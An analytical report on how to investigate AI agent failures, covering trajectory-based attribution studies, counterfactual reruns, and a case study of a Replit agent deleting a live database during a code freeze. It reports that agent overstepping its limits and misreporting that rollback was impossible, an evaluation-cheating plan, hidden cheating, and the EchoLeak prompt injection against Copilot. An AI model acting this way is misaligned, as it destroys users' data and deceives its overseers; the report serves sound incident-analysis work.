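Labels also let people count incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. The MIT AI Risk Repository lets users compare incidents by year, severity and type of risk. A regulator deciding whether to look first at deepfakes or medical chatbots needs totals like these more than a detailed account of one case. But the totals measure media coverage, so a theme can grow because reporters have become interested in it.

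Labelling can be the first stage of a deeper study. CSET's researchers labelled more than 200 incidents by type and harm, then used the incident data again in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* to examine how the harms came about. Dividing the work this way is sensible if the database keeps the original reports.

The argument from poor evidence is much weaker for a company that has the agent's trajectory (the recorded sequence of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results). PocketOS's customers could know only that their reservations had disappeared, but someone with the trajectory could check where the agent found the token, what it expected the command to do, and whether anything in its instructions should have stopped it.

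## Finding and testing the cause in an agent's record

A CREAM analyst starts from a visible error and needs evidence for each step back toward its cause. For an AI agent, the record of the run, called the trajectory, supplies much of that evidence. The investigator can often also rerun the agent with one thing changed, which isn't possible with a human pilot. But both people and AI systems struggle to find where a run went wrong in a long trajectory, and many real incidents don't meet the conditions for a useful rerun.

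### The first error, the decisive error and the harm

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer's parcel arrives late. At step 3 the agent opens another customer's order by mistake, but it notices and opens the right one. At step 8 it takes the compensation rate from an outdated policy. At step 12 it pays the customer €15 too much. The first error is at step 3, and the harm appears at step 12. The decisive step is step 8, because correcting it would have led to the right refund.

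A CREAM search would start from the payment and work back to the outdated policy. An investigator who started from the first wrong step would study a mistake that did no harm. Such mistakes are common. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Only one error in each run was critical to the failure, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others.

Researchers define the step they are looking for differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the agents acted correctly afterwards. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run that both teams labelled, Zhang and colleagues marked a mistake from which the agents recovered by switching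 from a web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the coordinating agent made up a detail about a file.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) mark the agent's first mistake and judge it only on what the agent knew at the time, as Dekker recommends for judging pilots. Two annotators independently agreed well on which step it was, with a kappa of 0.73. The first mistake doesn't always cause the run to fail, since agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake.

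### How often AI systems find the step

Who&When, a collection by Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together to answer questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. At best, it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have found the step about 12% of the time.

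An investigator may not need the exact step. On the longer runs, GPT-4o found that step in about 4% of cases when given the whole record at once, but came within five steps of it in 43%.

Results have since improved a great deal. On the 126 short runs, which come from teams of agents assembled by a program, Qi and colleagues found the step in 48.4% of cases. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0%, and the best method compared in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 45.2%. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and are usually much longer. *FALAT* reports the highest of these results on those runs, 29.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 27.6% when simply asked to find the step, so elaborate methods add little on these runs.

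Some of the apparent skill may come from the way researchers build and label their collections. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined, mainly because most of their customer-service agents failed by giving up. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made success impossible. For the other 530, the convention was to label the point where the agent stopped trying. It is hard to say when an omission happens, as with the late heart pill.

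Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as having 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives good evidence that the inserted error mattered, but the shortcut of naming the last step is still right 49.4% of the time, according to *RecordRoute* (2026).

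Even careful human labels can leave out an important event. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the text of the 58 Magentic-One runs and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The scaffolding then returned a final answer that no agent had produced. Most of the original labels for these runs attribute the failure to one of the other agents. Those labels may still be right, because an earlier mistake could have doomed the run before the filter stopped it. But each label names only one agent and one step, so it can't record both the mistake and the filter stop.

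Wang, Wen and colleagues also traced each failure back to its origin, which in 37 of 88 runs came before the step the human experts had called decisive. They used Claude for this, so these origins are less certain than the crashes.

### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, comes closer to a CREAM analysis because it records evidence before choosing a category. It generates rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the run so far, then tests each step against the rules that apply. In one example, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that the number had to match the shop's product data, recounted the options and recorded a violation.

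A language model reads the list of violations and the trajectory, then identifies the critical step. It also uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions to choose one of nine categories, such as misinterpreting a tool's output or inventing information. The team tested this on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. Three annotators had independently labelled 30 of these runs and agreed very well, with an average kappa of 0.89.

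The table compares AgentRx with the same kind of judge without the violations or the checklist.

| Type of task | Runs | Median steps | Step found: judge alone | Step found: AgentRx | Category right: judge alone | Category right: AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 30% | 43% | 31% | 47% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 33% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 52% | 62% | 47% | 59% |
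| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80% | 83% | 59% | 66% |

The violations and the checklist help, but less than the table suggests. It shows the best figures for each task among several versions of AgentRx, and the step and category figures sometimes come from different versions. The 83% for cloud incidents was also easier to reach, because a typical run there had only three steps to choose from.

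In the retail runs, a third of the failures happened because the agent didn't have enough information from the user, which was the most common cause. AgentRx never identified this cause correctly in the version for which Barke and colleagues published results by category, possibly because it looks for rules the agent broke, and an agent that lacks information may not break any. An investigator who relied on AgentRx would then tend to blame the agent for gaps in its instructions.

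AgentRx can also misidentify a symptom as the cause. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded and planned the rest of its work around the file. AgentRx instead identified the cause as a content filter that blocked the run much later.

### Rerunning the agent with one thing changed

A rerun can test whether a suspected cause made a difference. In the refund example, the investigator could restore the shop's system to its state just before step 8 and let the agent continue 20 times with the old policy in its folder and 20 times without it. Suppose these were the results:

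| | Wrong refund | Right refund | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy in the folder | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Old policy removed | 5 | 15 | 25% |

The old policy raises the failure rate by 55 percentage points. A single rerun without the old policy would have shown little, because the agent sometimes gets the refund right even with it present.

The result still doesn't prove that the old policy caused the original mistake. If five runs in 20 go wrong without the policy, then about five of the 16 failures with it would probably have happened anyway. Assuming that removing the policy never makes the agent fail, the other 11 failures imply a 69% chance (11 of 16) that the policy caused the original one. This is much more informative than a link table, which can only show that a cause is possible.

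#### Repairing a step

Canale and Soulis (2026) used reruns in *ReplayRCA* to test how well AI models diagnose failures. They asked 13 models to choose one step in each of 62 failed runs from a simulated online retailer and replace the agent's action at that step. The same agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its original one. The second set provides a baseline, since agents often succeed on another try. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

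The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the original action. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Always choosing the last step worked badly here, cutting GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

In one run, the agent had failed to send the customer a complete email. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in five runs out of five, compared with one out of five with the original. Another model changed the amount of the last refund instead, and the agent went from three successes in five runs to none. Five runs of each kind is a small sample. If changing the refund had made no difference and three of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would be among the five with the original refund about one time in 12.

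A repair can work without removing the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Stronger brakes might have prevented the subway collision, but weak brakes don't explain why the operator passed a red signal.

Other repair studies have weaker controls. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced single steps and reported repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. They counted a step as responsible if any of three replacements worked, and did not compare this with rerunning the original step. On three of their four sets of tasks, they also had a model predict the new outcome instead of running the rest of the task. On the fourth, a set of programming problems, they ran the repaired code and fixed 41% of the failures. Asking the model to revise its own answer fixed 80%, but usually changed much more of the code.

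Qi and colleagues turned each diagnosis into advice and restarted the agent on the task, which raised success by 10.8% on average. But good advice can help an agent even if it doesn't identify what went wrong the first time.

#### Changing the conditions

Many causes in CREAM's tables are conditions, such as an inadequate procedure, and a rerun can test these too. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that, where feasible, varies the model, its written instructions and its tools separately. If none of these changes isolates the cause, the system records "multi-cause or unknown". This is sensible, because a change in the instructions may not have caused the failure that followed it.

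Another condition is the state that earlier work left the project in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 36.5% of the bugs when they had to build on their own earlier changes, and 58.9% when the researchers gave them a correct version of the code each time. This is good evidence that earlier mistakes make later failures more likely, and no one could have obtained it by reading the trajectories.

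### When a rerun can mislead

The rerun has to start from the same situation as the original, which is hard to achieve. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of an AI model, so a model's randomness could not affect the result. The restored runs still differed from the originals in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

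The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers saved the missing position, every difference disappeared. None of the differences had changed the final score, but an investigator can't use the score alone to explain why a particular step happened.

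Jaineet Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models run by a provider can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to prevent this. The investigator therefore has to compare how often an outcome occurs over many runs.

Real tools are a bigger obstacle to rerunning an agent. Shah's method doesn't cover tools that change the outside world, and Canale and Soulis worked in a simulation. An investigator can't have the agent pay a real supplier again, and a website it read in March may look different in June. The investigator can play back recorded pages, but if the agent takes a different path, it may request a page that nobody recorded. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. A rerun with its successor would test a different agent, which might not make the same mistake.

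Causes can also mask one another. Suppose the shop's calculator is faulty too, and either the calculator or the old policy is enough to make the refund wrong. The refund would stay wrong if an investigator removed only the policy or repaired only the calculator. Testing them one at a time would therefore lead the investigator to rule out both, and only correcting both at once would reveal the causes.

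The opposite problem arises when a failure needs two causes together. Removing either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah therefore tests the steps in many combinations and averages each step's effect. In an artificial case where two steps had to go wrong together, the method gave them almost equal shares of responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the run, so in practice the method tests only a sample of them.

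Reruns also reveal little about causes within the organisation. They can show that an agent with narrower permissions would not have deleted a database. To find out why someone gave it broad permissions, the investigator still has to ask people and read documents.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator will naturally look there for an explanation. Unlike an operator's interview after an accident, this text is produced before anyone knows the outcome, so it contains no hindsight. It can also cover every step, while an operator may remember only a few. But some providers hide the full reasoning from their customers, so the investigator may have only a summary or nothing at all.

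The reasoning may also leave out what drove the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's effect, which the researchers could detect only because they had also asked the questions without hints. These models are now old, and answering test questions is not the same as working as an agent.

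The model also rereads its written reasoning when deciding what to do next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a paper by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which tested how models respond to the same false claim from different sources. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. An early mistake in the reasoning can therefore cause later ones.

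An agent's written record may leave out some information about a failure. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing a step) departed from its activity in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure identified the failed one 79% of the time. A similar measure based on the agent's written messages did so 55% of the time, although it did about as well as the internal one when a different model played the customer. An investigator can use the internal measure to choose which runs to examine, but not to find out why they failed.

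The evidence an agent ignored may be as important as the reasons it gave. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, evidence against the agent's mistaken belief appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. As Dekker argued about the pilots near Cali, the presence of the right information doesn't explain why nobody used it.

An investigator can question a human operator further, and may learn what the operator was trying to do or usually did in that situation. Operators can misremember or want to avoid blame, and investigators check their accounts against other evidence. Questioning an agent afterwards is less useful. Unless it has stored something elsewhere, the model has no memory of the run beyond the record it receives, so its answer is another interpretation of the same text.

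Investigators can check an agent's reasoning more directly. Suppose an agent deletes a folder after writing that it contains only temporary files. Investigators can restore the state before the deletion, replace that sentence with "The folder contains the only copy of a customer's records", and run the agent from there many times. If it deletes the folder as often as it does with the original sentence, the belief it wrote down probably didn't cause the deletion.

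## A linked scheme for agent failures, tried on one incident

An investigator can test a suspected cause by rerunning the agent, but first has to think of the cause. CREAM's link tables help investigators find possible causes when a person made the error. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that applies the tables to an AI agent's own errors, or one that compares linked and flat classification on the same agent incidents. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* mentions a modified version of CREAM, but only in a discussion of how AI can help assess human operators.

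The most similar proposal for agents is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which links broad groups of causes but not the individual causes within them.

### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues modelled their framework on human-factors methods, which trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to one person's error. They cite the four levels of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System as an example. Their four kinds of cognitive error come from Xing et al. (2017).

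| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, scaffolding | A security scanner misses a malicious instruction |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A limit on requests keeps a support agent from looking up an order |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | An agent overlooks part of a user's request |

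Suppose a coding assistant has to add payments to a website. It makes an observation error if it overlooks existing code and plans to write it again. It makes an understanding error if it doesn't realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. It makes a decision-making error if it builds its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists, and an execution error if it leaves out the error-handling code.

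In this framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. An appendix lists 29 system or contextual factors and 17 cognitive ones but doesn't link them, so an analyst could connect any of the 29 to any of the 17, which makes 493 possible pairs. The appendix also omits excessive access to tools, which Ezell and colleagues discuss elsewhere and which contributed to the PocketOS deletion.

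The framework has no group for the organisation, so an investigator would have nowhere to record why a company gave an agent so much access. It also counts failing to act as a cognitive error, so it mixes visible errors with their causes, as the schemes Hollnagel criticised in 1993 did.

Ezell and colleagues assume that an agent observes, understands, decides and acts in that order, whereas Hollnagel thought people do these things in varying orders. Ezell and colleagues do allow the sequence to repeat, so a misunderstanding in one cycle could make the agent overlook something in the next, but their framework has no link for this.

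### EchoLeak and the records investigators need

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

Public information was enough to identify a system factor and a contextual factor. The system factor was that the scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious instructions nor stopped the private information from leaving. The contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox where an attacker had placed a message. The cognitive error remained unclear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden command for a request from the user, or it may have recognised the command as malicious and followed it anyway. Marking outside text more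 clearly might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts that the scaffolding built from it, the model's reasoning and outputs, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report state the exact version of the model and system, the tools involved and what they allowed the agent to do. Developers should keep the more sensitive records and give them to investigators on request. These include complete logs, a history of changes to the training and scaffolding, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident.

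Privacy concerns and storage costs limit how long developers can keep such records. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy at the time of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They suggest a similar default period, which developers could extend when an investigation needs more time. Some approved customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing by default, so a full investigation may be impossible.

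### Other borrowings from safety research

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI agent counterpart for each cause in the "dirty dozen", a well-known list of twelve causes of human error. For example, they compare fatigue to a task that requires more context than the agent can process. Their table doesn't show whether one cause might lead to another.

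Leveson's approach to safety as a problem of control has produced linked schemes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents tables that link causes to effects. In one example, a controller has a wrong picture of the process, so it doesn't use a kill switch and the system breaks a safety constraint. The tables describe how people could lose control of an AI system, not what caused a particular accident. For past accidents, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a related method called CAST. A company that had already mapped who controls what in its system could reuse that map in the investigation.

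Rahman and colleagues recorded links between mistakes within individual runs. An AI model classified 6,967 mistakes that people had already marked, decided whether each was new or resulted from an earlier one, and recorded the step that caused it. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from earlier errors. Reasoning and planning errors were more often the initial errors. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. These links only connect steps within a run, so they can't lead back to a badly chosen permission or a manager's decision.

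Two AI models agreed fairly well on the broad family of a mistake (kappa 0.66) and on whether it was new (0.64), but poorly on the exact category (0.30). Both were Google models, so this doesn't show how well people would agree. The results still suggest starting with a few broad categories.

### An illustrative link table

The scheme below is an untested illustration, not a published method. It keeps CREAM's separation of error modes from causes but adapts both to AI agents.

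Suppose an agent has to back up a customer's folder, wait until the backup is complete and then delete one old file.

| Error mode | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A call that the agent leaves out, repeats, makes out of order or makes without being asked | Deletes the file without making a backup |
| Wrong object | The wrong file, database, account or recipient | Deletes a file from another customer's folder |
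| Timing | A call that comes too early or too late | Deletes the file before the backup is complete |
| Extent | A call that affects too much or too little | Deletes the whole folder |

The scheme omits force and direction because they describe physical movements, and it replaces distance with extent. Duration and speed don't need separate modes, since an analyst can use timing to record a process that runs too long or requests that follow one another too quickly. The scheme would need the physical modes again for an agent that controlled a robot.

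An error mode here is a call that the software carried out, not just one the agent attempted, so anything that should have blocked the call can count as a cause. This avoids the difficulty in the subway case, where the signal spacing helped explain the collision but not why the operator passed a red signal.

In the link table, model and training factors replace the person group, while technology and organisation remain. It has ten consequents.

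| Category | Consequent | General antecedents | Specific antecedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error mode | Sequence | Unverified belief, instruction not followed, excessive access | None |
| Error mode | Wrong object | Missed observation, unverified belief, excessive access | Similar names |
| Error mode | Timing | Missed observation, instruction not followed, excessive access | Slow response from a tool |
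| Error mode | Extent | Unverified belief, excessive access | Ambiguous file path |
| Model and training | Missed observation | Inadequate information | Text no longer in the model's input |
| Model and training | Unverified belief | Missed observation, inadequate information | Training that rewards answering without checking |
| Model and training | Instruction not followed | Missed observation, unverified belief | Conflicting instructions, hostile instruction, training that rewards finishing the task |
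| Technology | Excessive access | Design failure | Test and live data in one database, permission broader than the task, limit stated only in the prompt |
| Technology | Inadequate information | Design failure | Documentation unavailable to the agent, misleading error message |
| Organisation | Design failure | None | No review of possible damage, known risk left in place, deadline pressure |

An "unverified belief" means the agent acted as if something were true without checking it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents, gives this category some support. False premises triggered 30.7% of the errors that decided the outcome. In one run, an agent received a message that `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to perform the operation, which is a different problem.

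Most of the other links are based only on judgement and individual incidents. The associations that Shah and colleagues found among software faults could suggest more links, but someone would have to test them first.

The stop rule is the same as CREAM's, except that the analyst also records whether a branch ended because it reached a specific cause, because evidence was missing or because the table lacked an entry.

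The scheme would need a rule for changing the table when entries are missing. The operators of one agent system, described in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), split a category or added one after two failures in a row that didn't fit. They had first sorted failures by the job or file where each occurred, but found the same mechanisms in unrelated jobs. Sorting by mechanism was more useful because one defence could then protect every place where a mechanism might occur. The operators classified their own system's failures without independent coders, so it is unclear whether anyone else would reach the same categories.

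### The deletion of SaaStr's database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which Fortune (2025) reported held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to leave live systems alone.

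On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live (production) database. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would conduct a postmortem to determine what had happened.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described rollback as reversing database changes.

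According to SaaStr's account, the agent could reach the live data because Replit's apps used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't expected. He also found that he could tell the agent to stop making changes but couldn't enforce the instruction.

Accounts differ on some details that affect the analysis. SaaStr says that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to break the freeze. The Register quotes his remark about eleven warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people the agent had created, so the warnings may have been about invented records instead. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion. But The Register reports that Lemkin complained about fake data before he discovered the deletion, so at least some of it probably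 had another purpose. The OECD entry also refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data.

The public explanation for the deletion comes largely from the agent. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune reported that the agent said it panicked because database queries came back empty. SaaStr's account repeats this reason, but the agent gave it afterwards, in reply to an angry user. The tool results from just before the deletion would be much better evidence.

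### Labels and a tree for the same incident

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* classifies the deletion as "lack of capability or robustness". It also records that the AI was the cause, that the outcome was unintentional and that it happened after deployment. A program assigned these labels. The OECD's labels include safety, accountability, IT infrastructure, and economic and reputational harm. The OECD entry lists the AI system's task as "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots", neither of which describes changing a database.

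The next table applies the illustrative links to the incident. It starts from three errors: the deletion, the wrong advice about rollback and the invented records. The last column shows whether the public record supports each link.

| Consequent | Antecedent | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: sequence, nobody asked for it | Excessive access | Masad confirmed that an agent in development deleted live data | Yes |
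| Excessive access | Test and live data in one database | Lemkin's account, Replit's decision to separate them | Yes |
| Excessive access | Limit stated only in the prompt | Lemkin could not enforce the freeze | Yes |
| Excessive access | Design failure | Masad said such a deletion should never be possible | Yes |
| Design failure | Any of its three specific antecedents | None | No |
| Deletion | Instruction not followed | The agent acted during a freeze | Yes |
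| Instruction not followed | Unverified belief | The agent's later remark about empty queries | No |
| Instruction not followed | Missed observation | None | No |
| Instruction not followed | Training that rewards finishing the task | None | No |
| Wrong advice: sequence, omitted check | Unverified belief | Rollback worked after the agent had ruled it out | Partly |
| Unverified belief | Inadequate information | The agent lacked Replit's documentation | Partly |
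| Inadequate information | Documentation unavailable to the agent | Lemkin's account, Replit's later change | Yes |
| Invented records: sequence, nobody asked for them | Unknown | Lemkin's belief that the agent was hiding bugs | No |

Another analyst could reasonably classify the deletion under timing, because it happened during a freeze, or under wrong object, because the agent was working in development. The illustrative table lists excessive access as an antecedent of all four error modes, so the analyst could still identify the shared database as a cause. But the choice of mode would affect any count of error modes, as the overlapping modes in CREAM also do.

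The wrong advice fits the scheme less well, because a false statement is not a tool call. Recording it as an omitted check assumes that the agent didn't know rollback was possible and could have looked it up. It is unclear from Fortune's account whether the agent was unaware of the recovery options or made up its answer.

The tree shows how the deletion was possible, but not why the agent tried it. After more than 100 hours of work, the instruction to freeze changes might no longer have been in the model's input. The agent quoted an instruction against further changes when Lemkin questioned it, but this doesn't show that the text was in its input before the deletion. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that incident repositories are especially inconsistent in how they record interactions between agents and their users. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records that include everything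 the model received before it acted, which would help here.

The branch about design failure would need different evidence. Investigators would have to interview the system's designers and read their earlier discussions. Lemkin wrote on 19 July, after the deletion, that Replit had said improvements were "coming soon", so the remark doesn't show that Replit knew about the danger beforehand.

### Which repairs follow

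A developer who saw only the label "lack of capability or robustness" would probably try to improve the model, whereas the tree suggests changing the system around the model.

| Cause | Possible repair | Replit's response |
|---|---|---|
| Test and live data in one database | Separate the databases | Began introducing separate databases in July 2025 |
| Limit stated only in the prompt | Block changes during a freeze | Announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat |
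| Documentation unavailable to the agent | Give the agent access to it | Announced access on 1 August 2025 |
| Design failure | Check every route from the agent to live data | Not known |

Replit (2025) announced the documentation access together with a new display that made the two databases easier to tell apart. SaaStr considered the planning mode useful but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

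According to Replit's later documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. But if the agent adds or deletes tables in the development database, those changes carry over to the production database when the user publishes the app, so a mistaken deletion could still reach the live data. Replit may have other safeguards against this, but someone following the design-failure branch should check for routes like this.

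This comparison is rather unfair to flat classification. A list with the three entries "shared database", "unenforceable freeze" and "missing documentation" would suggest the same main repairs without any links. SaaStr's account, written after Replit had announced its changes, contains such a list. Wang, Zhu and colleagues labelled the incident "insufficient control", which also points towards an enforceable freeze. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) offers another compromise by recording the type of failure, who was responsible, the stage of the work and the capability involved as separate dimensions.

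The links add information about which repair addresses which failure. A manager who could make only one repair would need to know this. Access to the documentation might have prevented the wrong advice, but there is no reason to think it would have prevented the deletion. Separate databases would have protected the live data but would not have stopped the agent from changing code during the freeze.

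The example also can't show that the illustrative table works well in general, because the table's entries were written with this incident already known, which is why "Test and live data in one database" fits perfectly. The table fits the website deletion of March 2026 less well, because it has no category for a user who didn't review the commands. The OECD's entry attributes that deletion to overreliance on the agent and a lack of manual review.

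A fair test would finalize both schemes before anyone saw the incidents. Several analysts would then classify the same new incidents with each scheme and recommend repairs, and other people would judge the repairs without knowing which scheme had been used. The flat scheme should include specific causes, since outperforming a scheme with only broad labels such as "safety" would prove little.

### Where agents differ from human operators

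Even a successful test would leave some doubts about using a method designed for people. Other drivers may not share one driver's dangerous habit, but every copy of a model has any dangerous habit the model learned in training. A hundred deletions by agents running the same model are therefore weaker evidence of a general problem than a hundred deletions by unrelated systems. A second agent assigned to check the first may have the same weakness.

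People can share causes too. An airline's pilots may all have taken the same inadequate course, and New York's subway operators all relied on signals spaced according to the same outdated calculation. An analyst can account for shared causes by recording the model version and counting incidents separately for each version. But a shared cause can't by itself explain why one run failed when thousands of others succeeded, so the analyst also has to find out what was different about that run.

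Training causes are also hard to isolate. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. An entry such as "training that rewards finishing the task" could suggest a single cause where several changes interacted. A developer could make the table more precise by adding some of the 13 training-related factors in Ezell and colleagues' appendix, but outsiders would rarely have the evidence to choose among them.

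Hostile instructions have no close counterpart in CREAM's tables. The nearest human equivalent is a fraudulent message that persuades an employee to transfer money. An attacker can rewrite an email until an agent obeys it, whereas an ambiguous label on a control panel doesn't change when the operators learn to read it. Removing one route may only lead the attacker to another, and past counts may not predict what the attacker will try next.

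The illustrative table includes "hostile instruction" as a specific antecedent, but ending the branch there would miss useful repairs. In the EchoLeak case, an investigator would also want to know why the scaffolding let the hidden instructions through and why nothing stopped the private information from leaving. A linked scheme can handle these questions because they lead to ordinary failures of technology and design, but predicting the attacker's next move would require a security analysis.

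An agent may also do harm because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. An agent that carries out such a plan perfectly has made no slip. An analyst can still record an error mode by comparing the action with what the user wanted, but no entry in the illustrative table clearly describes a competing goal. The analyst might choose "unverified belief" and recommend giving the agent more information, which wouldn't help if it already knew it was cheating.

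Adding "wrong goal" as a general consequent, with training rewards and conflicting instructions among its antecedents, would partly solve this, but the evidence would be harder to obtain. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour, so an innocent-looking record wouldn't rule out a wrong goal. The agent's goal is also uncertain in the case of Replit's invented records. Lemkin thought the agent was covering up bugs, but it could also have been filling an empty database with sample data as part of building the app.

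Terms taken from human psychology can also suggest the wrong repair. Bellay and colleagues' counterpart of fatigue is too much context, which is fixed by giving the agent less text rather than by rest. They describe the counterpart of pressure in two ways. In their table, it means putting speed ahead of accuracy, but in the text they compare it to an agent that completes two of five steps and reports completing all five. An analyst who saw only the label "pressure" wouldn't know which problem to fix.

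Ezell and colleagues say that their cognitive errors are categories for analysis and don't imply a human-like mental state. This defence is reasonable if each category has a definition that an investigator can check. "Belief" in the illustrative table needs such a definition too. It should mean only that the agent's action depended on something being true, whether or not the agent had anything like a human belief.

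"Ran a destructive command after a query returned no results" would be a better category for the Replit deletion than "panic", which no one can check from the public record. With the original records and a safe copy of the system, Replit could test whether empty results made the deletion more likely by rerunning the agent many times with empty results and many times with normal ones.
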